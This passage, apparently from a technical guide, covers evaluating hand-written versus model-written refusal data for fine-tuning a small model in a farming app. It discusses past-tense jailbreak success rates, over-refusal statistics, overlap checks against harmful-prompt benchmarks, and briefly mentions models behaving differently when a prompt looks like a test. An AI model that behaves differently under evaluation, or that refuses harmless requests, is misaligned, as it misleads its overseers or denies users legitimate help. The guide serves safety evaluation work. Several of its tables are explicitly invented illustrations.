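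| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix also worked on requests that the fine-tuned model hadn't trained on, though it caused more and more false refusals. But a single model had reworded both the training and test requests, following the same instructions. The 0% result therefore comes from test requests whose wording has the same distribution as the training requests, and it doesn't show how the fine-tuned model would handle another kind of indirect question.

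For the farming app, past-tense prompts should include real questions about history. A student may well ask how traders moved khat before refrigerated lorries, and a model that refuses every question about the past would wrongly refuse to answer.

### When the same-distribution score is the right one

A score on test prompts like those in the training pool is valid for traffic that resembles that pool. If the developer draws prompts at random from the app's logs and farmers keep asking the same kinds of questions, a random split gives a sound estimate of next month's block rate. Repeated prompts can belong in such a test if users repeat themselves. An outside test full of elaborately disguised requests could make the app look much worse than it is in daily use.

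Traffic changes over time, and a split by date, where the developer trains on older logs and tests on newer ones, accounts for some of this change. For the small language model in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, accuracy was 40.4% with a split by date and 43.8% with a random one. Neither kind of split covers an attacker who studies the app and looks for wording that gets through.

Prompts invented by a developer or a frontier model resemble real traffic only as far as their author guessed well. They can also favour one set of refusal examples over another. Suppose two small models are trained on prompts from different sources, and each blocks 95% of prompts from its own source and 80% from the other. Each model then leads by 15 percentage points on a test drawn from its own source.

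*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when it compared models trained on many prompt templates with a model trained on one template per dataset. The many-template models had a larger lead on a validation set that reused their training templates than on a test where the templates were new to every model. The extra templates did help, but the validation set overstated how much.

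### Finding near-duplicates and benchmark overlap

The first check for overlap between training and test prompts is to convert both sets to lower case, remove spaces and punctuation, and look for exact matches. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared safety training data with three public tests. Only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 unsafe XSTest prompts overlapped with the training data, but 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts did, 185 of them exactly. The researchers then reported BeaverTails results only for the prompts that didn't overlap.

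Official training and test splits also need checking for shared prompts. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in Aegis 2.0 had a prompt that was also in the training set. In 34 of these, the label differed between the two sets. The researchers removed the duplicates before scoring.

The second check looks for near-copies. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, divides each prompt into every run of eight consecutive characters, called shingles. For two prompts with shingle sets $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard similarity is

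$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The table compares four prompts with "How to smuggle khat across borders?", ignoring capitalization and spaces.

| Prompt | Shared shingles | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "How to smuggle khat across the border?" | 15 of 33 | 0.45 |
| "How to smuggle ivory across borders?" | 12 of 35 | 0.34 |
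| "How to export khat across borders?" | 11 of 34 | 0.32 |
| "What's the best way to sneak khat past customs?" | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, all four would pass as new prompts, including the first, which is almost a copy. Short prompts score low because one changed word affects many of their shingles. Lowering the cut-off to 0.33 would catch the prompt from the same template but come very close to flagging the harmless question about exports. The developer should therefore keep a record of templates and seed prompts instead of reconstructing them from the text afterwards.

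The last prompt is a paraphrase, which neither check detects. *HARC* (2026) reports that one of its training sets overlaps with the test attacks "in topic but not in exact prompt", so an unknown number of requests may still mean the same thing. To look for paraphrases, the developer can compare prompts by meaning, using the method described earlier for removing duplicates from a training set. A person then reads the few training prompts closest to each test prompt and decides whether they make the same request.

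The benchmark itself needs the same checks. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K math problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85. A random split of AdvBench would therefore put many near-copies in both the training and test sets.

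Duplicates also make a result look more precise than it is. *FUSE* counted 162 effectively unique prompts among the 200 in one of its test sets. If those 162 were independent of each other, a confidence interval calculated for 200 prompts would be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}$, or about 1.11.

Benchmarks can also contain prompts from other benchmarks. The set of harmful requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used includes some from AdvBench, so a developer who trains on AdvBench can't treat that set as entirely new. Looking up each benchmark's sources takes a few minutes and can reveal reworded prompts that a text comparison misses.

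None of these checks can show whether the base model's pretraining data included a public test. To get prompts that are certainly new, a developer can have someone outside the project write 50 after the base model's release and keep them out of all training data.

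## Comparing hand-curated and model-written refusals fairly

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained the same small model twice on the same prompts, once with human-written refusals and once with refusals from a frontier model. The closest comparison is in the appendix of a 2024 OpenAI paper on larger models, where the two sources gave almost equal results. Other studies compare human data with automated data but also change the prompts, the amount of data or the training method.

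### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to replace most of the human safety data in reinforcement learning. Their method splits a policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

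$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader, and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each prompt, ranging from an ideal response to one with forbidden content. They adjusted the weights so that better responses scored higher by a fixed margin.

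When the policy changes, the developer edits the rules instead of collecting new labels. But the rules are specific to one policy. OpenAI's rules for plain refusals required a short apology and nothing beyond the refusal, so the farming app's finished reply would score lower under them because it has no apology, mentions the law and offers help with permits. The method also needs a strong grader. OpenAI's largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly on average, and the next largest only 74.8%.

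The table shows how members of the research team rated the largest models, which were comparable in size to GPT-4. The raters didn't know which model had written each response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, $2ab/(a+b)$.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
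| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

A model with no safety data has a higher F1 score than one trained on human safety data, so the safety and over-refusal columns need to be read separately. The model trained on human data was the safest and scored lower only because it refused too much. It was also safer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where Llama Guard 2 classified 98.8% of its responses as safe, compared with 95.2% for the model trained with rule-based rewards.

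The model's false refusals had a cause unrelated to human judgement. In the first attempt, it refused every harmless prompt in the test because only a third of the harmless training prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. Mu and colleagues then added a low-ranked refusal to each harmless training prompt and retrained the model. A different correction might also have changed the F1 score, so the table is weak evidence about how human and model authors compare.

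### The same paper's supervised stage

Before reinforcement learning, each model went through supervised fine-tuning, and here the experiment comes close to the missing one. Both sets of safety examples used the same pool of about 6,700 prompts. In one set, experienced annotators supplied the ideal response. In the other, a model wrote it to match the policy and automatic filters checked it. After this stage, a medium-sized model had an F1 score of 89.8 with the human data and 89.9 with the model-written data. Its refusals had the required style 53.9% and 56.2% of the time. (The appendix also lists safety and over-refusal separately, but the two headings appear to be swapped. F1 is the same either way.)

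Each F1 score has a standard error of about 1 point, so these results are consistent with a true difference of nearly 3 points in either direction. Variation between training seeds could hide a larger difference.

The human set was also partly mixed. Annotators could write the ideal response themselves or paste in one from a model, and the paper doesn't report how often they did each. The two sets also sometimes differed in which prompts they refused. Annotators agreed with 85% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as one to answer. The test also relied on the same kind of yes-or-no statements that had been used to filter the model-written responses, which may have favoured those responses.

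Whether people or a model wrote the refusals made little visible difference to that model when the policy was detailed and the annotators were trained. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's size, and a much smaller student might be more affected by unfamiliar wording.

### Comparisons that change more than the author

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguards from four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by training them on harmful answers. They then trained one copy of each model on pairs of its own responses, ranked by automatic scorers, and another on about 70,000 pairs ranked under human supervision. The self-trained copies scored 17.1% better for safety on attack prompts, with 6 to 11 times less data. When people rated the responses, the advantage was only 7.9%.

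People contributed rankings to the larger dataset, not handwritten refusals. The smaller dataset also used attack prompts aimed at each model's weaknesses, and these prompts may explain the result just as well as the responses do.

Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025), in *AnswerCarefully*, used handwritten responses. They added 1,464 Japanese examples to about 132,000 general ones and trained a 13-billion-parameter model. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 44.5% to 27.4%. But they didn't train a version on model-written answers to the same questions, and their test questions came from the same project as the training data.

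Asking people which text they prefer can't establish which text is better for training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers preferred an Anthropic model's responses to those of human writers 56% of the time. But the prompts were general and mostly easy, and a response that readers like may still be a poor training example.

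### A crossed design

A fair experiment has to vary the author and the checking separately. Suppose people and a frontier model each write refusals to the same 1,000 prompts, and the developer trains a small model on each set before and after item-by-item human review. These block rates are invented:

| Author | Unchecked | Every refusal reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 90% |
| Frontier model | 80% | 91% |

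Someone who compared only reviewed human refusals with raw model output would report a 10-point lead for people. The full table shows that most of this lead comes from the review. Averaged over both columns, the effect of having people write is

$$\frac{(84-80)+(90-91)}{2} = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

and the average effect of review is

$$\frac{(90-84)+(91-80)}{2} = 8.5 \text{ points}$$

The averages hide the fact that review helped the model-written set almost twice as much, so the developer should publish all four figures.

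Reviewers shouldn't know who wrote a refusal. They also shouldn't edit it, because if a reviewer rewrites a model's draft, the experiment no longer compares two authors. They can either approve the refusal or return it to its original author to revise, with a reason.

The design needs two more training sets. The student writes one, and the same reviewers check it. The other is the control set from the pilot, which contains only harmless examples and is used for an equal amount of training.

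Six training sets with five seeds each make 30 runs. If each run took 45 minutes, as STAR-1 did for an 8-billion-parameter model, all 30 would take less than a day on the same eight graphics cards. Five seeds is a minimum because the results of Fraser and colleagues varied so much between seeds. If the differences between paired runs varied as much as Heimann and Jacob's did, five pairs would measure the average difference only to within about 4 points.

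The experiment should use several writers and several frontier models and report the results for each separately, because running more seeds can't show whether the result depends on one gifted writer or one badly chosen model.

Differences in length can distort the comparison. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared answers to two sets of ordinary questions. The human answers averaged 104 and 126 words, while those of two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 202 and 287. If refusals differ in the same way, the model-written set will contain about twice as many training tokens. The developer can compare the two sources without word limits to see which works better, then repeat the comparison with the same limits for both to see whether length explains the difference.

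The test prompts should come from someone who supplied none of the training data, and the judge should come from a model family that wrote none of the refusals. A reference answer may also help the judge. When Suzuki and colleagues gave GPT-4 a handwritten reference, the correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.51 to 0.67, close to the correlation between two annotators. *HREF* (2024) found that, on general instructions, human-written references helped LLM judges more than model-written ones did.

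In this experiment, however, a handwritten reference could favour the student that learned from handwritten refusals. Comparing each student's response directly with a human one could instead favour the student that learned from model-written refusals, because, according to *HREF*, judges probably prefer the style of model-written text. Judging responses against a written policy, without a reference answer, is safer here.

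### Reading a mixed result

Suppose the experiment produces the following invented results, from one training run per source and 100 prompts per test. Both sources answered the same training prompts.

| Test | Hand-curated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution test, blocked | 96% | 92% |
| Outside test, blocked | 71% | 78% |
| Harmless look-alikes, refused | 6% | 11% |

The hand-curated version's four-point lead on the same-distribution test is too small to count as evidence. Even if the hand-curated version blocked every prompt the model-written version did plus four more, the paired test would give $p = 2/2^4 = 0.125$. For the look-alikes, the lowest possible $p$ is $2/2^5 \approx 0.06$. On the outside test, $p$ could be as low as 0.016, but it would be 0.14 if the model-written version alone blocked 12 prompts and the hand-curated version alone blocked 5.

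If more seeds and prompts confirm all three differences, the developer can say that the hand-curated data gave this model a higher block rate on familiar requests and fewer false refusals, while the model-written data gave it a higher block rate on this outside test. The results still wouldn't show that people write safer refusals or that model-written refusals generalize better to other tests.

The hand-curated model may refuse unfamiliar prompts less readily, whether or not they are harmful. The gap between block rate on the outside test and false refusal rate is 65 points for the hand-curated model and 67 for the one trained on model-written refusals. By that measure, the two models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones about equally well.

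Which model to ship depends on the app's traffic. Suppose farmers send 100 harmful requests and 300 harmless look-alikes in a month. If the harmful requests resemble the outside test, the hand-curated model gives 29 harmful answers and 18 false refusals, while the model-written version gives 22 harmful answers and 33 false refusals. The developer has to decide whether avoiding 7 harmful answers is worth 15 more false refusals. If the harmful requests resemble the training prompts instead, the hand-curated model gives fewer harmful answers (4 against 8) as well as fewer false refusals.

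### Equal count and equal budget

Training on 1,000 refusals from each source compares the quality of the examples. A developer with a fixed budget must also consider quantity, because the money that pays for 300 handwritten refusals might pay for 3,000 generated ones.

The table assumes, as before, that a refusal takes ten minutes to write and five to review. It also assumes that staff cost $40 an hour. Generating 3,000 responses costs $39 at the prices given earlier. The quick reading takes 73 seconds per response, as in the *FalseReject* validation study. Both sources need the same policy, so the table leaves out the cost of writing it.

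| Data | Staff hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 handwritten, all reviewed | 75 | $3,000 |
| 3,000 generated, 150 reviewed | 12.5 | $539 |
| 3,000 generated, all read quickly, 52 rewritten by hand | 73.8 | $2,992 |
| 3,000 generated, all reviewed for five minutes | 250 | $10,039 |

Quickly reading all 3,000 generated responses costs about as much as producing the handwritten set only if no more than 52 of them (1.7%) need rewriting. If both sources get the same five-minute review, $3,000 buys 300 handwritten refusals or about 900 generated ones. Generated refusals then outnumber handwritten ones by three to one instead of ten to one, and the ratio shrinks further if reviewers reject many drafts.

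The appendix to Mu and colleagues' paper compares the two kinds of data at equal human effort. Their rule-based method used 518 human-labelled responses to tune the grader's instructions. When they cut the human safety data to the same number, the F1 score after supervised fine-tuning fell from 89.8 to 84.8, and the share of refusals in the required style fell to 1.1%. The model-written data had an F1 score of 89.9. Different people had labelled the two sets, so the researchers treat this as a rough estimate. It suggests that model-written data can outperform human data at equal effort, although the two perform about the same with equal numbers of examples.

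The larger set won't always give better results. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit came from the first 250 safety examples, so another 2,700 on the same subjects might add little. They could also do harm, as extra bare refusal statements did to the Llama model in *Refuse without Refusal*.

A small handwritten set may also need more passes through the data. When Suzuki and colleagues repeated each of their 1,464 examples 16 times, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 27.4% to 15.3%, and the score on a general benchmark hardly changed. An equal-budget test should therefore include a version that trains on each of the 300 handwritten refusals ten times, to match one pass through 3,000 generated ones. Otherwise the handwritten set might do worse only because the model had too little training on it.

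### Combining human and model work

Most developers can combine the two methods by having people write the policy, a frontier model draft the refusals, and people edit the drafts. OpenAI's annotators worked partly this way when they pasted in a model's response as the ideal one, and AfriGuard divided the work similarly.

A sensible first step is to write about 50 refusals by hand, because writing them reveals gaps in the policy. For example, some of OpenAI's annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A model given the same incomplete instructions could repeat that mistake thousands of times. After correcting the policy, the developer can give it to the model with some of the handwritten refusals as examples.

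Editors may accept a fluent draft too easily. To measure this, the developer can hide 20 drafts with known faults among 400 ordinary ones. If an editor catches only 14 of the 20, the editor is probably missing roughly 30% of similar faults and needs fewer drafts per hour or clearer instructions. For the hardest prompts, it may be better to have people write a refusal before they see the model's draft.

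Writing refusals by hand is the better first choice when the policy is new or local, when a few hundred refusals are enough, or when the available models are weak in the app's language. It also avoids model providers' restrictions on using model output, which was one reason Suzuki and colleagues chose it. They didn't ask their annotators for local content, but 27% of the examples contained some.

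A frontier model is the better first choice for writing refusals when the policy is already detailed and the developer needs many categories, frequent revisions or a large number of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the student model already recognises most harmful requests and the main worry is losing general ability, the student's own refusals are worth trying first. Whichever source is used, people still need to check the examples where the app's policy differs from common practice, such as those about khat.

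### What a claim should report

*Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, May 2026) offers a useful format for the results. It proposes four checks for claims that a fine-tuning method makes a model safer. Konrad and colleagues designed the checks for a narrower problem, in which a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test than it does in ordinary use. They call this difference an installed gap.

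A claim passes the first check if the improvement is larger than sampling error, with all versions of a question counted as one observation. The second check repeats the test with questions on new subjects, and the third is whether the changes in the model's weights fit the claimed mechanism. The last is whether the method also works on a different task. The card lists any loss of accuracy separately, so that a good safety score can't hide it.

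The best case in Konrad and colleagues' audit shows why one score isn't enough. A modified training method reduced the gap by 15.6 points on the original 48 questions but by only 5.2 points on 300 new ones. The paired test required a reduction of more than 7.4 points on the new questions. Accuracy in ordinary use also fell by 11.9 points. They call this a "near miss", meaning a claim that passes some checks but fails or lacks others. "Missing evidence" means that nobody ran a check, and "undefined" means that the check can't apply.

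Only one of the 46 cases in the audit had results for all four checks, and none passed them all. Most cases involved one model, Gemma-2-2B. The audit therefore can't show how well the standard identifies methods that work, and the card is more useful as a list of what to report than as a pass mark.

The table adapts the checks to refusal data and applies them to the claim that hand-curated refusals make the farming app's model safer than model-written ones. In this example, runs with five seeds have confirmed the invented results above, but the developer hasn't equalised length or trained on unchecked refusals.

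| Check | Adapted to refusal data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Several seeds, with all prompts from one template counted together | Pass on the same-distribution test |
| New subjects | Harmful prompts from an outside author | Fail, 71% against 78% |
| Claimed cause | Crossed design with equal length and number | Missing evidence |
| Transfer | The same comparison with a second base model | Missing evidence |
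| Cost, reported separately | False refusals and ordinary tasks | 6% against 11% false refusals; ordinary tasks not yet tested |

The blank card in *Acceptance Cards* also has fields for the exact base model, the training settings, any overlap between training and test subjects, the baseline with its confidence interval, and the computing time. For refusal data, the developer should add who wrote and who checked each set, the hours and fees for each, the policy version, and the model that judged the results.

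The claim in the table is slightly too broad. The developer can still publish the narrower claim that hand-curated refusals gave this model a higher block rate on requests like those in its training data, with fewer false refusals.
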